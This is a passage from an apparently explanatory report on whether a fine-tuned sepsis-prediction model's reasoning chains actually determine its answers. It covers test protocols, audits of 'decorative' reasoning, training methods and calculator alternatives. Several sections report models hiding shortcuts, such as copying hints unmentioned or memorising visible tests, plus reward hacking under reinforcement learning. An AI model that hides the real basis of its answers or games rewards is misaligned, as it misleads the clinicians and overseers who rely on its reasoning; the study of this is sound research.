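The same test on the first day would reveal little. The 75-year-old man's platelet count of 310 is both in his record and in the chain, so the model could get the subscore of 0 from either. The second day's measurements, however, are not in the input. His urine output of 150 ml exists only in the text that the researchers supply, and a model that ignored this text would have to guess the subscore from the first day's readings. The model's unforced chains indicate how well it can guess:

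| Second-day subscore | Right when the model forecasts the measurements | Right when the researchers supply them | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 55.3% | 100.0% | 44.7 |
| Nervous system | 70.1% | 100.0% | 29.9 |
| Circulation | 70.0% | 99.7% | 29.7 |
| Lungs | 74.6% | 99.6% | 25.0 |
| Clotting | 83.9% | 100.0% | 16.1 |
| Liver | 94.5% | 99.9% | 5.4 |

The kidney subscore provides the best evidence. Supplying the real urine output and creatinine corrects it in about 1,340 of the 3,000 windows. A better forecaster might guess more subscores correctly, since the prompted 70-billion-weight Llama got 62% right, but the first day's record doesn't contain enough information to get close to 100%. The model therefore very probably uses the written measurements to produce the subscore.

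This inference comes from published averages, and it is much weaker for some organs because second-day values often resemble the first day's. For the liver, a model that ignored the supplied bilirubin could still be correct about 95% of the time. A better analysis would count only the windows in which an organ's subscore changes between the two days.

Forced decoding also tests only the link from measurements to subscores. When the model then writes a total of 9, the supplied measurements and the subscores both lead to that number, so the total could come from either. The same is true of the verdict. In normal use, the model writes the 150 ml itself, perhaps because it has already reached a sepsis verdict internally.

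### A test protocol for the 75-year-old

To find out which information the model uses, a tester has to make the sources disagree. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties that help in reading the results. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer beyond what the chain contains, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. Derivation correctness is evidence of sufficiency, but the other two properties require interventions like these:

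| What the tester changes | Result if the model uses the written step | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First-day platelets in the chain, from 310 to 45 | Clotting subscore 3 | Clotting subscore 0 |
| All platelet readings in the record to 45, with 310 left in the chain | Clotting subscore 0 | Clotting subscore 3 |
| Second-day kidney subscore, from 4 to 0, with urine left at 150 ml | Total 5 | Total 9 |
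| Second-day urine to 700 ml and kidney subscore to 0 | Total 5, no sepsis | Total 9 or a sepsis verdict |
| Second-day total, from 9 to 6 | No sepsis | Sepsis |
| Chain cut after the first day's total | Sepsis becomes much less likely | Sepsis stays as likely |

For the platelet test, the tester replaces the platelet count of 310 with 45, stops the text just before the subscore and lets the model continue. Repeating this with counts of 140, 90 and 15 should give subscores of 1, 2 and 4. A model that gets all of these right is applying the thresholds to the written number rather than just reacting to an odd value. Changing the count to 280 is a useful control because the subscore should stay at 0. The false count should not be 0, since the training chains may pair a platelet count of 0 with normal clotting.

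The tester should record the probability of each possible subscore as well as the subscore the model writes. If the false count lowers the probability of "0" from 0.99 to 0.60, the model will still usually write 0, even though the written count has some influence on its answer.

#### Changing the record

The second test reverses the first by changing the platelet readings in the record and leaving the chain alone. The two results should agree. If the model follows the record both times, the score does not depend on the platelet count written in the chain, and a doctor who corrected that count would not change the score.

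The tester can also change something the chain never mentions, such as lactate, which often rises in severe infection but is not part of SOFA. Suppose the tester raises the man's lactate readings but keeps the chain fixed up to the second total. The verdict should stay the same under the Heidelberg formula. If the probability of sepsis changes, the verdict depends partly on information that bypasses the chain. The model should be free to use lactate to forecast the second day's measurements, so this test only works if the forecasts are held fixed.

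The question states whether doctors suspect an infection, but the template puts this fact in the chain only after the verdict. A model that applies the definition perfectly must therefore take the fact directly from the question. This makes the Heidelberg chain incomplete by design, in the sense used by Jia and colleagues.

#### Changing a subscore or a total

If the tester changes the man's kidney subscore to 0 and the model still gives a total of 9, the model may never use the written subscores, or it may normally add them but use the measurements instead when the two conflict. The training chains contain no contradictions, so training did not determine how the model handles one.

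A consistent edit avoids this problem. With 700 ml of urine, a creatinine of 0.4 and a kidney subscore of 0, everything in the text leads to a total of 5 and no sepsis. The record can't contradict this, because it contains nothing from the second day. If the model still predicts sepsis, the verdict must come from a forecast it did not write down. This case matters most to a doctor, who may reject the forecast of 150 ml and would then expect the verdict to change.

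Changing the second total to 6 tests the last link. The template states the size of the rise after the verdict, which gives a further clue. "Increased by 1" would mean that the model used the altered total, and "increased by 4" would mean that it used the subscores or measurements instead. The model might even write that the patient will develop sepsis because the total increased by 1.

#### Cutting the chain

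In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed cutting a chain of reasoning short to see whether the model gives the same answer. For the 75-year-old, the tester would remove everything after the first day's total and compare the probabilities of "This" and "The" as the next word, because in the training text a septic ending starts with "This" and a non-septic one with "The". The tester would then restore the second day one organ at a time. Up to the liver, his second-day subscores add up to 5, as on the first day. If the model relies on the chain, the probability of sepsis should stay low until the urine output appears and then jump.

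The tester should use only the patient windows where the full chain ends in a verdict of sepsis, about 236 of the 3,000. Most other verdicts would stay the same however the chain was cut, because "no sepsis" is the usual answer.

This is also the least reliable of the tests. The model has never seen an ending directly after the first day's total, so it may be reacting to the unfamiliar text. Jia and colleagues found a related problem when they tested two models on science questions with a hint that changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains, and a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Hiding the chain changed DeepSeek's answers more than Qwen's, the opposite of what one would expect from these percentages.

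Running the protocol on all 3,000 windows requires no new training, only a script that replaces numbers and reruns the model. With that many windows, each estimated rate would be within about two percentage points of its true value. Staniek and colleagues have published their code, so any group with access to MIMIC-III and a fine-tuned model could run it.

### An audit of 14 models on medical questions

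Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on general medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 models and four sets of exam-style and research questions. They changed clinically meaningful details, for example by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", a mild condition into a severe one, or a child into an elderly patient. Then they checked whether the new chain of reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed.

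One example question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned, chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide.

These are the average results for the 11 models whose chains the researchers could examine. The two approximate figures follow from the others by subtraction:

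| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain does not mention the edit | 72.9% | about 16.6% |
| Chain mentions the edit | about 7.6% | 2.9% |

In 72.9% of cases, the edit affected neither the chain nor the answer. Only 2.9% of cases fit the pattern expected if new evidence changed the reasoning and the reasoning changed the answer. The audit includes three models from the Heidelberg comparison, none of them fine-tuned on sepsis chains. The share of cases in which neither the chain nor the answer responded to the edit was 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 51% for the small DeepSeek model. In 36% of the DeepSeek model's cases, the answer changed without any mention of the edit, so its lower figure is not a sign of better reasoning.

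Xu and colleagues also damaged the chains, for example by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and let the models continue. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero. They compared nine of the models' answers with and without a written chain, and the median difference was also close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B did 12 percentage points worse when it wrote a chain.

Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Acetazolamide, for example, may still be the best of the four drugs offered. It is more worrying that the chain mentioned the edit in only 10.5% of cases. A model could have taken the change into account without repeating the new word, but the share with no response was almost the same (74.3%, compared with 72.9%) when the researchers had another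 language model judge the chains by their meaning.

All the questions were multiple choice, which limits what a chain can contribute, because a model may recognise the right option without reasoning. In the damaged-chain test, the model still has the question, so it can also ignore the damaged chain and solve the problem again. Xu and colleagues had stored only the answers for the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 72.9% figure excludes them. None of the 14 models is a leading one by late-2026 standards.

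Xu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning decorative when the model's answer does not depend on it. They distinguish this from an unfaithful chain, which also misdescribes what the answer does depend on. A decorative chain can still help a doctor check an answer, just as a textbook explanation can.

### Why a computed score allows a sharper test

Testers can rarely be certain how an edit to a medical question should change the answer. A severe form of a disease may need the same drug as a mild one, so an unchanged answer can mean either that the model ignored the edit or that it correctly kept its answer after considering it. With SOFA, the tester knows the right response to every edit. Changing a platelet count from 280 to 45, for example, must raise the subscore from 0 to 3. The tester can therefore choose edits that cross a threshold, and if the model gives a wrong subscore, its value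 also helps show where the model got its information.

Redundant evidence causes a similar difficulty. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Their example is a man with a mottled rash on his feet and failing kidneys two weeks after a heart catheter procedure. Deleting the sentence about his raised eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A good doctor would probably also keep the diagnosis, because the remaining findings still support it.

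In the same test, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 24.4% of deletions on medical questions and after 74% to 88% on the other five tasks. Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because o4-mini wrote shorter medical reasoning with fewer separable steps. If so, deletion results depend on how the reasoning divides the evidence into steps as well as on whether the model uses that evidence.

Addition has no such redundancy. Without the 75-year-old's 4 kidney points on the second day, his other five subscores add up to 5. The test works only for steps that contribute to the result, so deleting the sentence about his liver, which has a subscore of 0, would be uninformative.

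### Training a model to depend on its chain

Asking a model to use its steps does not seem to be enough to make its answer depend on them. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share whose removal changed its answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to depend on their steps.

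#### Selecting chains by the effect of a false step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how much each step matters and use the result to choose training examples. The model first answers a question with a written chain. Software then replaces one step with an irrelevant fact, and the model continues from there. The score for the step is:

s = log p(original answer | original chain) − log p(original answer | altered chain)

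If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.90 to 0.09, the score is log 10, or 2.3. Swaroop and colleagues discard scores below 0.5, where the model usually ignored the false step, and above 8, where the text was usually gibberish. They fine-tune on the remaining altered chains, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They exclude the irrelevant fact from the loss so the model doesn't learn to write such facts.

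Across three models and three sets of questions, the average score was between 48% and 1,722% higher than for models trained only to answer correctly. The largest percentage reflects a very small starting value, as Qwen3-4B went from 0.03 to 0.58 on yes-or-no questions. At 0.58, a false step makes the original answer about 1.8 times less likely, so the answer does depend on the written steps, but not strongly.

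The method can also reduce accuracy. Mistral-7B solved 41% of school mathematics problems after this training, compared with 50% for the model trained on answers. The published margins of error are too small to explain this drop, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy.

The training examples may cause part of the difficulty. To protect accuracy, LIFT adds the correct answer to the end of many altered chains, which teaches the model to recover from a false step instead of following it. When the researchers gave these answers no weight, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on the mathematics problems rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

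#### Blocking the route from question to answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines extra training data with a restriction on how the model works in use. It adds three kinds of example to ordinary fine-tuning. The first pairs a question with a chain of reasoning that argues for a different answer, and uses that answer as the target. The second adds a misleading hint to the question but keeps the correct chain and answer. The third removes the question and leaves only the chain. In all three, the loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to follow a given chain without learning to write false ones.

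The restriction uses attention, the mechanism through which a language model takes information from earlier tokens. While the model writes its answer, the software sets the attention to the question's tokens to zero. The model can still use the question when it writes the chain. Wang and colleagues combined four tests of dependence into one score from 0 to 1 and measured the effect of each part of the method on Llama 3.1 8B:

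| Method | Easy science questions: dependence | Accuracy | Harder science questions: dependence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 92.2% | 0.297 | 86.2% |
| Extra training only | 0.217 | 94.6% | 0.320 | 88.8% |
| Blocked attention only | 0.627 | 93.4% | 0.630 | 84.4% |
| Both | 0.646 | 94.4% | 0.650 | 86.8% |

Across three models and four question sets, the full method scored on average 37% higher than the best competing method in each case. Average accuracy was about the same, 74.88% against 74.80%.

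Blocked attention accounts for nearly all of the gain, and some of that gain follows automatically from the blocking. One of the four tests replaces the whole chain with dots, so a model that can't use the question sees only the dots and the answer options and has to guess. On the easy questions, the full method's answer changed 63.6% of the time in this test, not far from the about 75% expected from random guessing among four options. The original model's answer changed only 4.2% of the time.

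Another of the four tests is more informative about the sepsis model. When the researchers gave the original Llama a chain altered to support a different answer, it scored 0.962 out of 1 for dependence on the chain. It can therefore follow a complete chain to a different answer, even though it doesn't need a chain to answer. This fits with the audit by Xu and colleagues, in which small, isolated damage had little effect. The result also makes the Heidelberg model more likely to follow a false platelet count, although nobody has checked.

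Blocking attention does not guarantee that the answer comes from the visible words, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model computes internal states as it writes each token of the chain. These states can carry information from the question, and the answer can still draw on them.

#### Changing how reinforcement learning updates the model

Jia and colleagues changed only the step of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights, leaving the model's attempts and rewards unchanged. In one version, the answer can't attend to the prompt during this step. In another, which gave the most consistent results, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the weight changes.

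They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied the hint but seldom mentioned it. With the altered updates, it mentioned the hint much more often. In a harder test, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only after training. The model trained only through its chain followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinary one, but when it did, the hint's influence was visible in the chain about 90% of the time.

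The benefit is therefore that a reader can see the shortcut, even though the model still takes it. On a programming task, the models still cheated by memorising the visible test cases, but after most of the altered training methods their chains showed it. That would still be useful to a hospital, because if a sepsis model relied on lactate, a doctor would want to find lactate in the chain.

#### Adapting these methods to sepsis chains

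Swaroop and colleagues warn that their collection of facts may lack suitable replacements for medical reasoning. A definition such as SOFA avoids this problem, because the code that wrote the original chains can also write false ones. It could pair the 75-year-old's record with a false chain in which he passes 700 ml of urine on the second day, scores 0 for his kidneys and does not develop sepsis. The loss would cover only the verdict, as in Wang and colleagues' method. Examples for the earlier steps could change a platelet count in the chain and apply the loss only to the subscore that follows.

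Blocking attention to the question would require a new template. The chain would have to state whether doctors suspect an infection before giving the verdict. Otherwise, the model would have to guess. In the experiments with exceptions, a diagnosis in the question can also change a subscore, so the chain would need to state the diagnosis first.

A complete chain would make a stricter method possible. The software could copy the finished text up to the second total, along with the infection status, and give it to the model in a fresh run without the record. No internal states would carry over, so the verdict could depend only on the copied text. Wang and colleagues removed the question in this way and got lower accuracy than with blocked attention, but their chains, unlike a complete sepsis chain, did not always contain everything the answer required.

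Making a model follow its chain makes copying errors more harmful. A model that copies a platelet count wrongly might still give the right subscore if it also uses the record, but one that depends on the chain will carry the error into the subscore. This should matter little on MIMIC-III, where the fine-tuned model copies platelet counts almost perfectly, but it could matter more at a hospital that records measurements in an unfamiliar format.

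Training on edited chains also makes the tests easier to pass. A model trained on thousands of false platelet counts may learn to follow the text only at that step. Swaroop and colleagues caution that their method could make a model appear more faithful than it is. A developer should therefore leave some edits out of training, such as every change to bilirubin and to the second total, and test the model on those.

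## Choosing between fine-tuning, prompting, a calculator and reinforcement learning

A calculator's code can compute the clotting subscore only from the platelet count, so nobody has to test whether it uses the count it displays. Anyone who only needs to apply a definition should therefore have a good reason to use a language model instead. Staniek and colleagues accept this, writing that their goal is "not to replace a calculator" and that the hard parts of the task are the exceptions and the forecasting, not the arithmetic.

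### Rule engines

A rule engine is a program that applies written conditions, such as "a urine output below 200 ml a day scores 4 points", to stored facts. It gives the same answer every time and takes a fraction of a second. A programmer can update it to SOFA-2 by changing the thresholds and adding the new inputs, whereas a fine-tuned model also needs new training chains and another 60-hour run.

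A calculator program is only as accurate as its code. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for 55 medical calculators against clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. The SOFA code mishandled the fraction of inspired oxygen and the dose ranges for blood pressure drugs. In a score for chronic diseases, the misspelled name "liver_diease" meant that patients with liver disease received no points for it. Correcting the spelling fixes the score for every later patient, but a model that learned the wrong scores from thousands of reasoning chains would need retraining. Finding such errors takes deliberate testing, though for SOFA a few dozen invented patients would be enough, with one on each side of every threshold.

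A rule engine also needs its facts in fixed fields. The Heidelberg records largely meet this requirement, so code can do all the scoring in that study. But the code can't forecast tomorrow's urine output or use a condition that a doctor mentioned only in a written note.

Each exception needs its own condition, but a programmer does not have to write them all. Inductive logic programming, which Staniek and colleagues mention, searches for explicit rules that fit a set of corrected cases. Given doctors' corrections to a few hundred charts, it might produce the rule that dialysis sets the kidney subscore to 4. A doctor could read that rule and delete it if it was wrong. Staniek and colleagues say their scenario differs because it has no agreed list of exceptions, but a rule learner could work from the same corrections. The study does not compare rule learning with fine-tuning.

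### What MedCalc-Bench tests

When the facts are in written notes, they have to be extracted before the calculation. MedCalc-Bench (Khandekar et al., 2024) tests both steps together. Each question consists of a patient note and a request for one value. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes the test set as 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. For most formulas, an answer within 5% counts as correct, but point scores and dates have to match exactly.

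Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the example of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dl. The question asks for his creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well his kidneys filter blood:

(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 ml per minute

The model has to find the numbers in the note and recall the formula. It also has to identify that the man weighs less than his ideal weight of 59.6 kg, so his actual weight applies. A mistake at any step gives a wrong answer, and the final score doesn't show where it happened.

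Language models helped to build the benchmark, as *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out, and audits have since found wrong labels. A maintained version called MedCalc-Bench Verified corrects many of them. These results all use that version:

| Method | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Qwen3-8B | 14.0% |
| One worked example in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% |
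| One worked example in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 69.5% |
| Calculator's rules in the prompt | GLM-4.6V | 81.5% |
| Model writes and runs its own code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% |
| Model extracts the values, stored code calculates | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, with code by GPT-5.5 | 86.7% |

The GLM result comes from Krohn-Grimberghe. Anthropic published the Claude result in February 2026, and the others are from Zhong and colleagues. The two highest scores are too close to rank, because with 1,100 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about two percentage points.

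Fine-tuning gained only 7 points over prompting with a single worked example, far less than in the Heidelberg study. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. The benchmark has 10,538 training examples, or about 190 per calculator, while the Heidelberg model trained on 15,000 reasoning chains for one definition.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Zhong and colleagues separated extracting a patient's values from calculating the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a Python program for each calculator from rules that the system had looked up online. The system tested each program on eight solved examples, and GPT-5.5 could repair it up to four times. For each new patient, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fills in a form with the values the calculator needs, and the stored program computes the answer.

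This system got 146 of the 1,100 questions wrong. In 80 of those, the small model filled in the form incorrectly. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so the answer key counted high cholesterol as a risk factor in his HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The model entered "false" for high cholesterol, and the score came out as 4 instead of 5.

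In the other 66 cases, the form was right but the result was wrong, usually because of a fault in the program. One program had to convert 163 mg of hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match and used cortisone's conversion factor. The result was 4.89 mg, while the benchmark's answer was 6.03 mg, which is also slightly off. The usual equivalence, 0.75 mg of dexamethasone for 20 mg of hydrocortisone, gives 6.11 mg. The benchmark may have cut the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037, which would explain the difference. Krohn-Grimberghe lists a rounding error of this kind in the steroid calculator.

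Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that eight random examples may not run every branch of a program. Correcting all 66 errors would raise accuracy to 92.7%. A hospital that uses only one or two definitions can write and test the code by hand, which would leave extraction as the main source of error.

Once code did the calculating, fine-tuning mattered much less. The same system using Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning reached 83.7%, only 3 points lower. Removing the form and the solved examples from the prompt lowered the score by 7.6 points. A developer should therefore define the form's fields carefully before paying for any training.

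The software should also run the calculator every time, because models don't always use one when they have the choice. Warner and colleagues gave many models a calculator and a Python interpreter for MedCalc-Bench. Some improved considerably, while others hardly changed or got worse. On 24 of the 54 questions where GPT-5.1 did worse with tools, it had not used them. In 13 cases, Gemini 3 Pro received the correct result from a tool and then submitted a different answer.

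Medical calculation is harder in more realistic tasks. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), the requests are vague and the model has to search a database of patient records. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a calculation accuracy of 33.9%, compared with the 61.3% Krohn-Grimberghe lists for it on MedCalc-Bench. Training may help a model use code more reliably. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) combines fine-tuning with preference learning, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

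### Prompting a current model

Prompting needs no training data, and it deserves a better trial than it got in the Heidelberg comparison, where data-access rules excluded commercial models. Krohn-Grimberghe's experiment suggests that including the rules in the prompt matters most. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 51.9% of the questions correctly without the rules and 81.5% with them. Adding instructions for working through the calculation raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. The 51.9% may be inflated, because the model had access to Python and may sometimes have used it. GLM-4.7, a related model tested on a quarter of the questions, improved from 36.0% to 85.5%.

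With rules and instructions in its prompt, GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe gave these to GPT-5.2-Thinking, along with search and other tools, and it solved 140. If it also solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. Some of the remaining errors were faults in the answer key.

Newer models have since replaced these, and the closest test of the autumn 2026 generation comes from outside medicine. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on calculating taxes and benefits for 100 American households and compares their answers with those of PolicyEngine's own software. On 30 September, GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0% exact matches, costing 2.7 cents per household, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7%. SOFA is much simpler than the American tax system, so a current model with a correct SOFA table in its prompt would probably make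 fewer mistakes. However, it would need to be nearly perfect to match the accuracy of a calculator, which costs almost nothing to run.

Long medical records are a bigger obstacle. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests how well models reason over long, fragmented records like those insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reaches 41.7%. Finding a platelet count is easier than summarising an insurance case, but these results suggest that even the newest models are more likely to miss a fact in the record than to misapply a threshold.

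### Rewarding the answer or each step

Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can write out the correct steps in advance but someone can grade an attempt. In the simplest version, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A common method compares several attempts at the same question and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

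Suppose a model writes eight chains for the 75-year-old, and six of them correctly predict sepsis. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct chains get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. Training applies a chain's advantage to every token in it, so if one of the correct chains wrongly gives the kidneys 3 points for 150 ml of urine, training makes that mistake more likely too. If all eight chains are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from this patient, which is one reason to fine-tune on worked examples first.

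A step reward grades the parts separately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, add the two signals together:

advantage of a step = advantage of the answer + 0.05 × advantage of the step's own grade

If only one of the eight sepsis chains has a wrong kidney step, that step's grade has an advantage of −2.65. After weighting, this contributes −0.13, so the total is 0.58 − 0.13 = 0.45. Because the total is still positive, training would reinforce the mistake, though less than before. To discourage it, a developer would have to set the weight on the step grade above about 0.22.

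Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to search medical literature and answer questions. Each step was a passage of reasoning followed by a search or an answer. Another language model graded the steps against 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reasoning applied the evidence to the patient. These are the percentages of correct answers for the model with 1.7 billion weights:

| Training | MedCalc-Bench | MedQA (medical licensing exam) | Average of seven tests |
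|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 48.6 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning and answer rewards | 49.8 | 52.4 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, answer rewards and step rewards | 56.2 | 53.5 | 47.1 |
| Answer rewards and step rewards only | 33.2 | 61.4 | 47.8 |

Fine-tuning improved calculation the most, by 25.6 points, but slightly lowered the exam score. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers then added 8.9 points on MedCalc-Bench, and rewarding steps added another 6.4. Without fine-tuning, the model did better on the exam but 23 points worse on calculation. The model with 4 billion weights showed the same pattern. For a fixed definition, fine-tuning on worked examples is therefore a better first step than reinforcement learning.

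The worked examples were less reliable than the Heidelberg ones. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote them, and Zhang and colleagues kept those with a valid format and a correct answer. A chain with a wrong step can pass this filter if its answer is right. Chains generated by code can contain programming errors but not a model's lucky guesses. The step grades in *FaithMed* have a similar weakness because they come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

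A program could grade each step of a sepsis reasoning chain exactly, but the fine-tuned Heidelberg model already applies the rules so well that reinforcement learning on those grades would improve it little. Rewarding the final prediction could do harm, because a model could get nearly all of the possible reward by always predicting no sepsis, and training could easily produce such a model.

Rewarding a model for its answer can also weaken the link between its reasoning and that answer. In one of the maze experiments, valid chains of reasoning became much rarer as accuracy rose. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. As training continued, accuracy rose, but the conclusion of the written reasoning matched the final answer less often. An extra reward for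 agreement restored the match, but training became unstable when the researchers combined this reward with training on misleading captions.

Zhao and colleagues measured only whether the reasoning and the answer agree, not whether the answer came from the reasoning. Their results may not apply directly to text-only models, but they are a good reason to track whether derivations are correct throughout any reinforcement learning on sepsis chains.

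### A hybrid for sepsis

For a hospital that wants a reliable score and a readable explanation, the best design is probably one in which code does the scoring and models do the rest. For the 75-year-old, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads his notes and fills in facts that the structured record lacks, such as whether he is on long-term dialysis. It copies the sentence that supports each entry.
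2. Code checks that the sentence really is in the notes and that all values are plausible. An oxygen pressure of 770 mmHg would fail this check.
3. Code finds the first day's worst readings and calculates the subscores, including any exceptions.
4. A forecasting model estimates the second day's measurements, and the same code scores them.
5. Code compares the totals, applies Sepsis-3 and prints the chain.
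6. The language model turns the chain into a short explanation, and code checks its numbers against the chain.

The Heidelberg group's 2024 system already combined a forecaster with ordinary scoring code. The language model would add an explanation and the facts from the notes.

In this design, the printed chain is a record of the scoring, because the code uses the same values that it prints. If a doctor corrects the forecast urine output, the code recalculates the subscore, the total and the verdict, so the system doesn't have to be trained to do this.

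Only the parts that still depend on a model are then uncertain. A copied sentence can be genuine but irrelevant, for example if it describes dialysis that ended years ago. An explanation can contain all the right numbers but give the wrong reason for them. The forecasts would be no better than before, so the system would probably still miss most septic patients.

Fine-tuning could improve the extraction, and a small model can run inside the hospital. Zhong and colleagues' system took an average of 2.6 seconds per patient on two graphics cards. A hospital with good structured records could start without the language model and add it only for facts missing from those records.

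| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | The facts are in fixed fields, and doctors can list the exceptions | Untested errors in the code |
| Prompting a current model | There are few cases and no training data, and privacy rules allow it | Occasional wrong scores, or mistakes in the prompt |
| Model extracts, code calculates | Some of the facts are only in written notes | Missed or misread facts |
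| Fine-tuning on chains generated by code | A small local model has to write every step itself, or learn exceptions from many corrected examples | Old thresholds persist after the definition changes, and the verdict may not depend on the chain |
| Reinforcement learning | Nobody can supply correct steps, but a program can grade attempts, and some attempts already succeed | The reasoning and the answer drift apart |

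## What a clinician or auditor can check in a displayed chain

Staniek and colleagues hope that written steps will earn doctors' trust, but how much trust a chain deserves depends partly on how much of it a doctor can check. Counting repeats, the chain for the 75-year-old man contains 50 numbers about him:

| Kind of statement | Numbers | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements from the first day | 16 | The lowest platelet count is 310 | Look in the record |
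| Results of applying the definition | 20 | A platelet count of 310 scores 0 | Use the SOFA table and arithmetic |
| Forecasts | 14 | Urine output will be 150 ml | Wait until the next day |

A doctor can find the platelet count in seconds, but has to add up every urine entry for the day to check the total of 1,095 ml. The bilirubin of 1 is probably a default value, so there may be no laboratory result to find.

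The calculated results are easy to check, but most of the fine-tuned model's mistakes are in the forecasts, which a doctor can't check when the alarm appears. In this chain, only the urine forecast changes the score.

A doctor can still judge whether 150 ml is plausible, for example from the last few hours of urine output. The forecast also becomes easier to check during the day. If the man keeps passing urine at his first-day rate of about 46 ml an hour, he will reach 200 ml in under four and a half hours, which rules out 4 kidney points. He will reach 500 ml after 11 hours. If his creatinine is still normal then, he gets no kidney points, which removes the reason for the alarm.

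### Why a false alarm can look sound

Suppose another man has the same first-day readings and a suspected infection, but passes 1,000 ml of urine the next day. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model writes the same chain for both men. One alarm is correct and the other is false, but no reader could tell which from the text. The problem remains with real patients, whose readings differ. In the Heidelberg test, about three quarters of the model's alarms were false, although every verdict followed from the steps before it.

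An auditor who reviews the chain a day later can compare the forecasts with the new measurements. But if staff treat the man in response to the alarm and his urine output recovers, the forecast will look wrong even if the warning helped him.

A false alarm under Sepsis-3 can also point to a patient who needs attention. *COMPOSER-LLM* is a sepsis warning system that reads clinical notes when its first prediction is uncertain. When clinicians reviewed its false alarms, they found that about 62% of the patients had a suspected or confirmed bacterial infection. The same review would reveal little about the Heidelberg model, because its formula already requires a suspected infection. An auditor could instead check whether the patient's organ function worsened, but by less than the required 2 points.

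The next day's record can't show whether the model used its chain to reach the verdict, which takes tests that alter the chain.

### Whether displayed reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes

Staniek and colleagues report no experiment in which doctors used their chains. Experiments with other kinds of AI advice give mixed results.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in different formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct:

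| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI (percentage points) | Doctors followed a correct diagnosis | Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

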